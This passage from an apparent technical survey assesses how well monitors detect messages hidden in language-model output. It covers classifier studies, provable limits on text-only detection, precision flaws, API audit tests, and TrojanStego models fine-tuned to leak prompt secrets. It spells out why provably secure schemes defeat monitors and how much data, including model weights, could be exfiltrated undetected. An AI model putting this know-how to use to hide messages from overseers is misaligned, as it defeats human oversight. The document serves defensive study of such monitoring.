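That explanation raises a problem, since GPT-2 also writes absurd sentences when they carry no hidden message. In these experiments, people wrote all the texts without hidden messages and GPT-2 wrote all the texts with them, so a classifier that had learned only to recognise GPT-2 could have achieved the same scores. Sentence length might also have helped it, since news sentences with arithmetic coding averaged 26.1 tokens, compared with 23.1 for human ones.

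One of the paper's results suggests that the classifier was in large part recognising the generator. Bai and colleagues also trained a general-purpose version, GS-Llama, which flagged 76% of movie sentences produced with Discop and 5.3% of the human sentences. But Discop leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so no test of the text alone can separate its output from ordinary GPT-2 output sampled with the same settings. The classifier must therefore have responded to GPT-2 itself or to its sampling settings.

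In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity*, Pang (2024) had four models of 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2) write film reviews in the style of IMDB, both with and without hidden messages. Pang then trained three classifiers built on BERT, a smaller language model, to distinguish each group from real IMDB reviews.

Pang reports F1 scores, which combine the share of message-carrying texts caught with the share of flagged texts that carry a message. The averages below cover all four models and all three classifiers.

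| Model-written text compared with human reviews | Hidden bits per token | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No payload | 0 | 85.1% |
| Discop | 0.25 to 0.49 | 84.7% |
| Meteor | 0.29 to 0.60 | 85.1% |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.55 to 0.95 | 85.4% |
| ADG | 0.10 to 0.44 | 86.9% |

Text with no payload was as easy to tell from human writing as text with one. Only ADG text was slightly easier to detect, and the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was often 2 to 4 percentage points. The pattern was the same for imitations of Shakespeare, where classifiers separated payload-free Llama 2 text from the original with F1 scores of 93% to 97%.

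A detector of machine-written text can still be useful on a forum where people write nearly all legitimate posts. On a company's own model server, where the model writes every response, the detector would flag most responses, with or without hidden messages. To train a classifier for such a server, the texts with and without hidden messages have to come from the same model, with the same prompts, temperature and token limits. Any difference the classifier then finds is much more likely to come from the hidden message.

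### When the innocent text comes from the same model

Huang, Just and colleagues (2024) ran this better-controlled test in *OD-Stega*. Their senders can hide more data by departing from the model's probabilities, up to a limit set by a parameter C. At each position, the KL divergence from the model's distribution can be at most C times the entropy. If C is 0.05, for example, a position with 2 bits of entropy allows a divergence of up to 0.1 bits.

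The three classifiers, in order of increasing strength, were a fully connected network (FCN), a transformer-based classifier (SeSy), and a version of GS-Llama built on Llama 3.1 8B. The training set included 200 texts with hidden messages at each of ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.1, and 4,000 texts without hidden messages from the same models. The test texts were 25 tokens long, with 300 at each value of C.

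Detection worked moderately well at the largest departures. SeSy and GS-Llama exceeded 70% accuracy when C was above 0.05, while FCN hardly reached 70% even at 0.1 and wrongly flagged many more texts that had no hidden message. When C was below 0.01, all three missed more than half of the texts with hidden messages. Compared with no departure, texts carried about 20% more hidden data at C = 0.01 and up to 55% more at 0.05.

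For C = 0, Huang and colleagues trained a separate GS-Llama classifier on 500 texts with a hidden message and 500 without. On 1,000 new texts, it flagged 248 of the 500 that carried a message and 250 of the 500 that did not. Its accuracy was 49.8%, about what guessing would give. With a sample of this size, its true accuracy is unlikely to be much above 53%. The same kind of classifier had flagged 76% of Discop's sentences when the texts without messages were written by humans.

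A score at chance shows that this classifier found no difference between the texts, but one may still exist. The senders never used the least likely tokens, which together made up 2.5% of the probability at each position. If the innocent texts were generated without this restriction, about 47% of them would contain at least one such token, and a monitor with the model's probabilities could immediately rule out a hidden message in those texts. The paper does not specify whether the innocent texts had the same restriction.

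The decline as C shrinks agrees with Cachin's definition of security, which also limits what any better classifier could achieve. If K is the total KL divergence of a text in bits, accuracy on equal numbers of innocent and message-carrying texts cannot exceed

1/2 + 1/2 × √(K × ln 2 / 2)

Suppose the entropy averages 3 bits per token and innocent texts follow the same token restriction. At C = 0.01, a 25-token text then has a divergence of 0.75 bits, and no classifier can be more than about 75% accurate. A 100-token text has a divergence of 3 bits, and the formula no longer limits accuracy. When Huang and colleagues retrained their detectors on 100-token texts, accuracy was also higher throughout, though it followed the same trend as before.

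Even this experiment does not entirely isolate the effect of the hidden message. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a KL limit, the change to the model's distribution that makes room for the most hidden data is equivalent to raising the temperature. A classifier trained on such texts learns to recognise a raised temperature, so it would presumably also flag ordinary text generated at a slightly higher temperature.

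The choice of innocent text probably also explains some conflicting results for Discop. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* reports that three classifiers, including SeSy, reached only 50% to 51% accuracy on Discop's output and 52% to 56% on ADG's. These figures are close to Huang and colleagues' result at C = 0 and far below Bai and colleagues' figures. They are hard to interpret on their own because the paper's main text does not specify the innocent texts used for comparison.

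Classifiers also score about 50% on that paper's own method, but for a different reason. The method leaves an ordinary text unchanged and puts the information in a fine-tuned model that the receiver uses to read the text. A classifier given only the text therefore has no evidence of a hidden message.

### Unfamiliar methods, subjects and models

A monitor rarely knows which hiding method a sender uses, so a classifier has to work on unfamiliar methods. Bai and colleagues designed GS-Llama to do this. They trained it on 10,000 movie sentences made with arithmetic coding, 5,000 tweets made with Huffman coding, and equal numbers of human sentences from the same two collections. They tested it on other combinations of collection and method, using 1,000 human sentences per collection and about 1,000 message-carrying sentences per method.

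Within the movie collection, GS-Llama flagged 93.5% of the sentences made with arithmetic coding, which it had trained on. The rate was 89.8% for ADG, 83.9% for Huffman coding and 76% for Discop. Huffman coding had been the easiest method to detect when each classifier was trained on the method it was tested on. It probably ranked lower here because GS-Llama had learned from the other movie sentences to flag clumsy writing, and Huffman sentences are unusually predictable. Bai and colleagues found that short, very fluent sentences caused many of their classifiers' errors.

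The 93.5% may be somewhat too high, because some test sentences may also have been used in training. GS-Llama was trained on 10,000 sentences of each kind, as many as the movie collection contained in the earlier experiments, and the paper does not say whether the test sentences were new. GS-Llama scored 94.1% on this combination, compared with 89.4% for the Llama classifier trained on it alone.

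A change of subject did more damage than a change of method. The next table shows GS-Llama's results for arithmetic coding in each collection.

| Collection | In the training set | Message-carrying texts flagged | Innocent texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Yes | 93.5% | 5.3% | 94.1% |
| Aclimdb | No | 92.0% | 3.3% | 94.4% |
| News | No | 74.4% | 12.4% | 81.0% |
| Tweets | Yes, with Huffman coding | 77.0% | 21.7% | 77.7% |
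| Commonsense | No | 71.0% | 22.5% | 74.3% |

Aclimdb shares its name with a standard archive of film reviews, so it probably differed little from the movie collection, and news was a clearer test. On news, GS-Llama reached 77% to 82% accuracy across the three hiding methods, compared with 88% to 90% for Llama classifiers trained on news. It was usually more accurate than a small classifier trained on news, but slightly less accurate for Huffman coding, at 77.3% against 77.9%.

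The false-positive rate per sentence is the more serious problem. It ranged from 3.3% to 22.5% across collections, because some kinds of innocent writing resemble the text the classifier learned to flag. Someone who measured the rate on movie reviews and then monitored tweets would get four times as many false alarms as expected.

Tweets are difficult to classify partly because they are short, averaging about 11 tokens. The fine-tuned classifiers were less than 80% accurate on sentences under 10 tokens and at least 90% accurate on those over 20, and they made no errors on those over 70. Very short texts contain almost no evidence to judge. For example, the classifier wrongly flagged a tweet that consisted only of the word "Yay".

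None of these five studies trained a classifier on text from one language model and tested it on text from another. GPT-2 generated all of GS-Llama's message-carrying text, and Huang and colleagues trained their detectors on output from both of the models used in their tests. Pang's results suggest that the choice of model matters. Classifiers separated imitations of Shakespeare that carried no hidden message from the original with F1 scores of 93% to 97% for Llama 2 but only 81% to 82% for Qwen2, even though Pang trained a new classifier for each model. A classifier trained on one model's text would probably do even worse on another's.

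### Why accuracy on balanced test sets misleads

Most of these results are accuracies on test sets in which half the texts carry hidden messages. A classifier with 90% accuracy and equal error rates misses one in ten of the texts with messages and flags one in ten of those without. Because the test set is balanced, 90% of its flags are correct.

In real traffic, texts without hidden messages vastly outnumber texts with them. Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains a hidden message and the monitor checks a million texts. The classifier would flag 900 of the 1,000 texts with messages and 99,900 of the 999,000 without, so fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct. At the same base rate, about 2.7% of GS-Llama's flags would be correct on Aclimdb, its best collection in the table, and about 0.3% on Commonsense.

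Ranking classifiers by accuracy can also put them in the wrong order, as it does with two of the older classifiers that Bai and colleagues tested on movie sentences with arithmetic coding. The false-positive rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Messages flagged | Innocent texts flagged | Correct flags at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
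| LSTMATT | 74.4% | 68.4% | about 20% | 0.34% |
| BiLSTMDENSE | 69.3% | 45.2% | about 6.5% | 0.69% |

LSTMATT is more accurate, but the share of flags that would be correct is twice as high for BiLSTMDENSE. Neither classifier is good enough to act on alone. The F1 score has a similar weakness to accuracy, because it also depends on the mix of texts in the test. A classifier that flags every text gets an F1 score of 67% on a balanced set.

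None of the five studies reports what share of hidden messages a classifier catches when the threshold allows very few false alarms, for example one in 10,000 innocent responses. Bai and colleagues come closest by listing the number of false alarms among 1,000 innocent sentences, but their lowest figure is 33. Yi and colleagues added innocent texts to the practice stage with the imbalance of real traffic in mind, but they too reported accuracy and F1 on balanced sets.

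GS-Llama also has no threshold to adjust, because it answers only yes or no. A monitor could instead read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" and flag only the texts with the highest values. This would reduce false alarms, but how many hidden messages it would still catch can't be worked out from an accuracy figure, because that depends on how well the highest scores separate texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones.

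Measuring such low rates would also require much larger test sets. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 innocent texts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 innocent texts with no false alarms.

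## Text that follows the model's own probabilities exactly

Perplexity tests and trained classifiers look for differences between message-carrying text and innocent text. Some hiding schemes leave none, because averaged over many payloads and keys, they produce each text exactly as often as the model normally would. This sets a mathematical limit on every monitor that sees only the text, including a human reader, so better training or a larger classifier cannot overcome it.

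### The limit on every text-only test

The limit depends on the total variation distance between innocent and message-carrying text:

TV = 1/2 × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the probability of text x among innocent texts, Q(x) is its probability among message-carrying texts, and the sum covers all possible texts. A monitor that sees only the text is in effect a list of texts to flag. Its false-positive rate is the total of P over that list, and its detection rate is the total of Q. On no list can the two totals differ by more than the total variation distance, so

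detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

In the four-token toy model, a sender who uses all tokens equally often is at a single-token distance of 0.25 from innocent text. A monitor that flags the two rarest tokens flags 50% of the sender's tokens and 25% of innocent ones. The difference between these rates is 0.25, the largest the distance allows.

For real texts, nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are far too many possible texts. KL divergence is easier to work with, since the expected divergence at each token adds up over the text, even though each token depends on the ones before it. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance:

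TV ≤ √(KL / 2), with KL in nats

Suppose a scheme departs from the model by one millionth of a nat per token. Over 1,000 tokens the divergence is 0.001 nats, and the total variation distance is at most √0.0005, or about 2.2%. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% per text can therefore detect at most about 3.2% of message-carrying texts.

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose limit when the monitor tolerates few false alarms. Sorting texts into flagged and unflagged cannot increase the KL divergence between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages, and this gives a tighter limit. The table applies both limits to the same scheme at a false-positive rate of 1% per text.

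| Tokens in the text | Total divergence in nats | Highest detection rate (Pinsker) | Highest detection rate (tighter limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 72% | 36% |

At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, Pinsker's inequality caps the detection rate on 1,000 tokens at 2.2%, while the tighter limit caps it at 0.08%.

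If the divergence is zero, a monitor's detection rate equals its false-positive rate, however much text it collects. *Discop* (2023) explains that such a monitor does no better than random guessing.

The limit assumes that innocent text comes from the same model, with the same prompts and settings, which is why GS-Llama could still distinguish Discop's sentences from human ones. The limit also does not apply to a monitor that has the recorded random seed.

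### What the schemes guarantee

The theory is older than language models. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that secure hiding is possible if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist and the sender can draw samples of innocent communication. It defines a scheme as secure if every efficient monitor has only a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every further power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

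This guarantee is weaker than zero divergence because it covers only monitors with realistic computing power. A monitor that could try every key might find one that turns the text into a readable message.

*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (2008) analyses a scheme of this kind by bounding the total variation distance between its output and innocent communication. One term in the bounds is proportional to the highest probability any single innocent item can have, so the proven guarantee is weaker where innocent communication is predictable.

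The security proof for Meteor, a 2021 scheme designed for language models, relies on its random number generator. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops tools for evading internet censorship, any efficient monitor that could distinguish Meteor's output from the model's normal output could also be used to break the generator. Yet *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists Meteor, along with ADG, among the schemes that change the model's probabilities. The likely reason is that the program rounds the probabilities. A proof can hold for the rounded values, while the survey compares the output with the model's exact probabilities.

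*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2023), by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, presents a method that, like Discop, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It uses a coupling between payloads and texts, which links the two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either. The minimum-entropy coupling is the one that lets a receiver with the key learn as much as possible about the payload from the text.

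All these guarantees assume that the payload looks random, which senders normally ensure by encrypting it first. They also assume a good source of random numbers. In practice, sender and receiver expand a short shared key with a pseudorandom generator, so even a scheme with zero theoretical divergence is secure only against monitors that cannot break the generator.

Even if a scheme's average divergence from the model is low, a few positions with high divergence can reveal that a text contains a hidden message. Lantern's summary of the Discop paper gives a worst-case divergence of 9.01 bits per token for one earlier scheme on GPT-2. At such a position, the tokens the sender picks are typically about 500 times as likely under the sender's distribution as under the model's.

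Experiments with classifiers are consistent with the guarantees. Yan and Murawaki (2026) tested an exact scheme in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, with text generated by GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuned classifiers reached 47.8% to 50.6% accuracy, according to Lantern, and human readers reached 46.6% to 50.6%. But these classifiers learn from general patterns of wording and would probably miss a fault that affects one token in 100,000.

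### Entropy as the ceiling on the payload

A scheme that follows the model's probabilities can hide no more bits than the text's entropy, so its efficiency is the share of that entropy it uses. Lantern's summaries give this share for several schemes, with 2023 figures from the Discop paper's tests on GPT-2 and 2026 figures from Yan and Murawaki.

| Scheme | Comparison | Share of entropy used |
|---|---|---|
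| Discop, basic version | 2023 | 38% to 48% |
| ADG | 2023 | 78% to 84% |
| Discop, full version | 2023 | 92% to 94% |
| Minimum-entropy coupling, iterative version | 2026 | 71.4% |
| Discop, full version | 2026 | 95.2% |
| SparSamp | 2026 | 96.8% |

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) introduced SparSamp, which also preserves the model's probabilities. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) goes further in theory by proving a minimum rate of hidden data that approaches the average entropy. Better schemes would have little unused entropy left to exploit, so the payload size now depends mainly on how predictable the model is.

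On GPT-2, the full version of Discop hid 3.48 to 5.29 bits per token, which implies an entropy of roughly 3.7 to 5.7 bits per token. The rate depended on nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. Discop hid about a third fewer bits per token at the strictest setting, 80%, than at the loosest, 98%.

Newer models leave much less room for hidden data. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) attributes this to their sharp probability distributions, in which few tokens are likely at each step. When Pang had four newer models write film reviews, arithmetic coding hid only 0.55 to 0.95 bits per token. Huang and colleagues note that arithmetic coding hides close to as many bits as the entropy allows, so the entropy of those reviews was probably around 1 bit per token or slightly less. Discop hid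 about half as much as arithmetic coding in the same experiment, which would fit its basic version.

That is between a tenth and a quarter of the entropy implied for GPT-2, although the prompts and sampling settings also differed. A 500-token response from one of the newer models could carry about 275 to 475 hidden bits, or 34 to 59 bytes, which is enough for a password or a short key. At these rates, sending a 1-terabyte model hidden in 1,000 gigabytes of text per day would take about 34 to 58 days, and no test of the text alone would detect it.

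The server's owner can reduce the payload without detecting any hidden messages by lowering the temperature or dropping more of the unlikely tokens. Either change also makes the model's legitimate answers less varied.

### When finite precision breaks the guarantee

The proofs treat probabilities as exact numbers, but computers store both the probabilities and the random numbers that select tokens with limited precision. With 16 binary digits, for example, a random number can take only 65,536 values between 0 and 1. If the part of that range assigned to a token is narrower than the gap between neighbouring values, it may contain none of them. The sender then never outputs that token, although the model gives it a small probability.

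Cao, Wang and Hu call this fault low-probability vanishing, and in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026) they turn it into a detection method. A monitor can count rare tokens to find those that should turn up occasionally but never do.

The amount of text such a test needs depends on v, the total probability of the vanished tokens at each position. If v is constant, the probability that an innocent text of n tokens contains none of them is (1 − v)ⁿ. A monitor that flags every text without a vanished token catches all message-carrying texts, with a false-positive rate of (1 − v)ⁿ.

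| Total probability of vanished tokens | Tokens needed for a 1% false-positive rate | Tokens needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 182 | 364 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 9,200 |
| 0.0001% | about 4.6 million | about 9.2 million |

The first row matches the senders in Huang and colleagues' work, who deliberately dropped the least likely 2.5% to save computation. In the last row, the sender departs from the model by about one millionth of a nat per token, as in the earlier example. On 1,000 tokens, the best possible test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 1.001% of these texts, far below the 3.2% upper bound from Pinsker's inequality.

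Vanished tokens, which the sender can never produce, make the KL divergence depend on its direction. Cachin's definition averages over innocent texts, and the divergence is infinite because some of these contain a vanished token. The divergence is tiny when averaged over the sender's texts instead. The infinite value reflects the fact that one vanished token rules out the sender as the source of a text, while the tiny value reflects the fact that the absence of such tokens becomes suspicious only after a great deal of text.

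Higher precision makes the test much less useful. With 32 binary digits and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the vanished tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.0023%. The monitor then needs at least 198,000 tokens, or about 400 responses of 500 tokens, to reach a 1% false-positive rate. With 53 digits, it needs more than 400 billion tokens. Developers of the affected programs can therefore largely remove the weakness by increasing precision, without changing the underlying scheme.

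The monitor also needs innocent text in which these unlikely tokens appear. Ordinary sampling software has limited precision too, so the test works only if the sender's program is less precise. If the server drops unlikely tokens, innocent responses lack them too, so their absence is not evidence of a hidden message.

Practical schemes can also depart from the model's probabilities when they guard against decoding errors. The receiver may split the text into different tokens than the sender did, which can prevent the receiver from recovering the payload. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the sender checks for this and regenerates the text until it decodes correctly, so the output never contains a mismatch that would prevent decoding, while innocent output sometimes does. A monitor with access to the server's original tokens could look for these mismatches. If one innocent response in ten contained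 one, a run of 44 responses without any would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) encode a 32-bit message in the choice of random seed and let the model sample normally. This leaves nothing in the text to test unless the sender has to commit to a seed in advance.

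## Comparing outputs with those of a reference model

An analyst who can send prompts to a suspect model can compare its responses with those of a trusted copy. The analyst gives both models the same prompts, collects many responses from each, and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test does not require the suspect model's weights, probabilities or random seeds, so a customer can run it on a model behind an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text.

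Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. They also apply to hidden messages, because a scheme that departs from the model's probabilities changes the distribution of responses. A scheme that follows the probabilities exactly passes, provided the sender uses fresh randomness for every response. If the sender reuses the same random numbers and payload on a repeated prompt, the response is the same each time, which a two-sample test would quickly detect.

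### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two sets of responses with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two responses are. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. The MMD then compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

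MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here k is the kernel, x and x′ are responses from the reference model, y and y′ are responses from the suspect model, and E is the average over random pairs. With one-token responses from the four-token toy model, two responses from the reference model match 34.4% of the time. Two responses from a sender who uses all four tokens equally often match 25% of the time, and so do one response from the reference model and one from the sender. The MMD is therefore 0.344 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.094. If the sender used the model's own probabilities, the MMD would be zero.

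An MMD estimate from a limited sample is rarely exactly zero, even when the two models are identical, so the analyst has to know how large it gets by chance. Gao and colleagues drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times and recorded the MMD each time. They rejected the suspect model if its MMD was higher than 95% of these values. This gives a false-positive rate of 5% for each audit of a whole batch of responses.

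The main experiment used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. That is 250 responses, or at most 12,500 tokens, from each model. The suspect models were altered versions of five Llama and Mistral models. Some had a watermark, and others had undergone quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. The median detection rate was 77.4%, but the rate was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

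The watermark result is the most relevant here because a watermark is close to a one-bit hidden message. But this watermark deliberately distorts the model's probabilities, and many schemes for hiding messages distort them far less.

The kernel also misses some differences. Because the kernel compares responses position by position, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If a payload changes which tokens occur together but not those frequencies, the MMD stays at zero. Other kernels can eventually detect any difference, but they need more data. For example, one counts only identical responses, and a small sample may contain no duplicates.

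### The rank-based uniformity test

An analyst with the reference model's probabilities can use them to score each response. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt once to the suspect model and 100 times to the reference model. For every response, they find each token's rank in the reference model's list of candidates and average the logarithms of these ranks. They then calculate the suspect response's percentile among the 100 reference responses. If its score is higher than 93 of their scores, its percentile is 0.93.

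When the two models are the same, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If the suspect model picks unlikely tokens too often, the percentiles bunch near 1, and if it picks them too rarely, they bunch near 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest percentile. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, responses of up to 30 tokens and a false-positive rate of 5% per audit. The analyst therefore needs only 100 responses from the suspect model, but 10,000 from the reference model. The prompts are ordinary user questions and each appears only once, so a dishonest company would find it harder to recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model.

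Zhu and colleagues assumed that such a company might use the altered model for only some requests. They measured the detection rate at every fraction from none to all and averaged the results. A test no better than chance would score 0.05, the false-positive rate.

| Change to the suspect model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
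| Gemma-2-9B with 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| The same three models with 8-bit weights | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| A hidden prompt that removes safety limits (Mistral and Gemma) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests easily detected the hidden prompts but performed close to chance on most 8-bit models. A payload that shifts the output as little as 8-bit rounding does would probably go undetected too. The sample-size formula for perplexity tests gives a rough limit. With the variation between tokens assumed there, a test on 3,000 tokens has a 90% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.13 bits per token in average surprisal, at a 5% false-positive rate. Smaller shifts require more responses.

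### What a rejection proves

A rejection shows that the two distributions differ, but not why. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists possible causes, including fine-tuning, quantization, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds before the user's text), a backdoor, a software update and different graphics cards. It does not try to tell them apart.

Some detected differences have trivial causes. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on one commercial service, the MMD test rejected it in every audit and the rank test in 18.8%. The service omitted the space at the start of each response, which moved every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21.1%. They also compared each of their three models with itself on a different graphics card. The MMD test rejected the model in 8% to 14% of these audits and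 the rank test in 6% to 9%, although both had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

Harmless differences are common in practice. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular company) that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 as different from the published models. The outputs of one company's Llama-3 8B were about as far from the published model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. If none of the endpoints carried hidden messages, which seems likely, the audit had a false-positive rate of 35% per endpoint as a test for steganography.

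An analyst looking for a payload therefore has to rule out the other explanations, for example by asking the company for its settings and repeating the comparison with a reference model that uses the same settings. A company that owns the suspect server can do this easily, but it can also check tokens against the recorded random seed. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such checks from both of these tests.

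### Choosing the reference

An outside customer usually cannot match the company's settings, because honest companies choose their own temperature, drop unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words and add system prompts, often without documenting any of it. One solution is to accept a match with any of several reference versions. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published model.

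Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, extended the range to 16–19 configurations of each model. They set the alarm threshold so that audits under any of these configurations would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. With these thresholds, the MMD and rank tests lost all their power. In the two settings where they tried both, neither test detected a close substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests.

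Mei and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had adapted both tests themselves, so their comparison may be somewhat biased against the tests. But a separate run with sampling closer to Gao and colleagues' original design also detected nothing, even when the substitute answered 25% of requests.

One method scores each response by subtracting its total entropy from its total surprisal and dividing the difference by the standard deviation expected under the reference model. It then finds the temperature that brings the batch's average score to zero, and counts the responses that still score above 3. Companies' settings tend to shift the scores of all responses together, and the temperature adjustment removes most of that shift. Responses from another model remain as outliers.

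On 26 honest endpoints, this method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the main substitute models in 33% to 100% of audits, depending on the model and the length of the responses. The result also depended on which configurations the range included. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of the range, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits in one setting. An endpoint that documented adding its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits on short responses and 99% on long ones.

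The temperature adjustment should help detect hidden messages when a sender puts a distorting payload into a few responses and leaves the rest alone. But it could mask a payload spread evenly over all responses, because the most efficient way to make room for hidden data under a KL limit is equivalent to raising the temperature. In the toy model, a sender who writes as if the temperature were 1.5 instead of 1 can hide up to 1.89 bits per token instead of 1.75. The method would treat that text as coming from an honest company that uses a different temperature.

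### A model trained to leak

Choosing a reference is hardest when the suspect model is supposed to differ from the original. Suppose an institution downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned to write summaries. The fine-tuning is meant to make its output differ from the base model's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test detected fine-tuning in more than half of audits after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were program code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The institution therefore learns nothing new by rejecting the hypothesis that the downloaded model equals its base.

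Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) showed in *TrojanStego* that such a model can also leak secrets from its prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B on about 405,000 examples each to encode a four-letter secret from the prompt in the wording of the answer. The method divides the vocabulary into two halves, and each token encodes one bit by the half it comes from, so 32 tokens carry the whole secret. The fully fine-tuned Llama model encoded all 32 bits correctly in 87.4% of responses when the secrets were new but the prompts came from its training set, and in 56.1% when the prompts were also new.

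Three human annotators, deciding by majority vote, correctly classified 79% to 80% of individual texts as leaking or normal, where half came from leaking models. When the annotators saw a leaking and a normal text side by side, they picked the leaking one in 86% to 91% of cases. Unlike ordinary readers, they knew what to look for. They noticed odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared where the natural token was in the wrong half of the vocabulary.

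The institution can also disrupt a leak without detecting it, by fine-tuning the model again on ordinary examples. When Meier and colleagues did this to the leaking models, about 1,500 examples reduced the share of correct bits from 96% to 65%, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, the same as guessing.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* replaces the fixed division of the vocabulary with one that depends on a secret key, again at one bit per output token. Except for the fully fine-tuned Ministral model, the leaking models' text was about as coherent as that of their base models, and perplexity and KL divergence rose to levels the paper considers typical of heavy fine-tuning. The paper concludes that tests of output distributions are poorly suited to detecting this threat, because harmless and malicious training shift those distributions by similar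 amounts.

The reasoning is sound, but the paper averages KL divergence over only 20 prompts, and it takes the typical range from earlier work on preference training, not from harmless fine-tuning of the same models. Training on leaks alone reduced scores on four standard benchmarks by an average of 9 to 33 percentage points, which a careful buyer would notice. Mixing in 25% ordinary training examples made the drop much less noticeable. For the Ministral models fine-tuned with LoRA, it shrank to between 3 and 5 points.

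A better reference would be the same base model, fine-tuned by the institution on the same harmless data. This requires trustworthy training data, and two harmless training runs would still produce somewhat different models. The institution could fine-tune several harmless models, measure how much their outputs vary, and flag only differences larger than that, but it would then miss any leak that shifts the outputs by no more than this amount.

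The institution could also use the suspect model as its own reference, by comparing its outputs on two sets of prompts that differ only in a made-up secret. Ordinary fine-tuning affects both sets of outputs alike, but a leak of this type changes which tokens appear at particular positions, and the MMD test is sensitive to that change. However, the institution would have to guess what sort of secret triggers the leak, and even a harmless model's wording may depend slightly on the secret.

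### How much a payload has to shift the model

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* also uses two theorems to argue that a model could hide far more than one bit per token without a suspicious shift. Both theorems assume that the vocabulary is divided into n groups and that the payload selects one group at random for each token, so each token carries log₂ n bits. The leaking model has to make the most likely token in the selected group its top choice.

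The first theorem gives the smallest KL divergence from the base model that makes this possible. The cheapest change is to bring the required token and its stronger competitors to the same probability, their geometric mean, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If Z is their sum before rescaling, the divergence is ln(1/Z) nats. The required token is already the top choice one time in n, so the average is

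KL ≥ (n − 1)/n × average of ln(1/Z)

In the paper's example, the top token has a probability of 0.5, the required token has 0.3 and all others share 0.2. Giving the first two equal weight puts each at √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.387, before normalization. The weights then sum to a Z of about 0.974, and the divergence is about 0.026 nats. The paper applies this figure to 1,024 groups, or 10 bits per token, and finds it far below the shift expected from ordinary fine-tuning.

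The example does not support that conclusion, because it assumes that the required token is always the second most likely. With 1,024 equally likely groups, this almost never happens. The top two tokens belong to at most two groups, and the most likely tokens in the remaining groups share a probability of 0.2, or about 0.0002 each. Making such a token the top choice requires a divergence of about 1.2 nats, nearly 50 times the divergence in the example.

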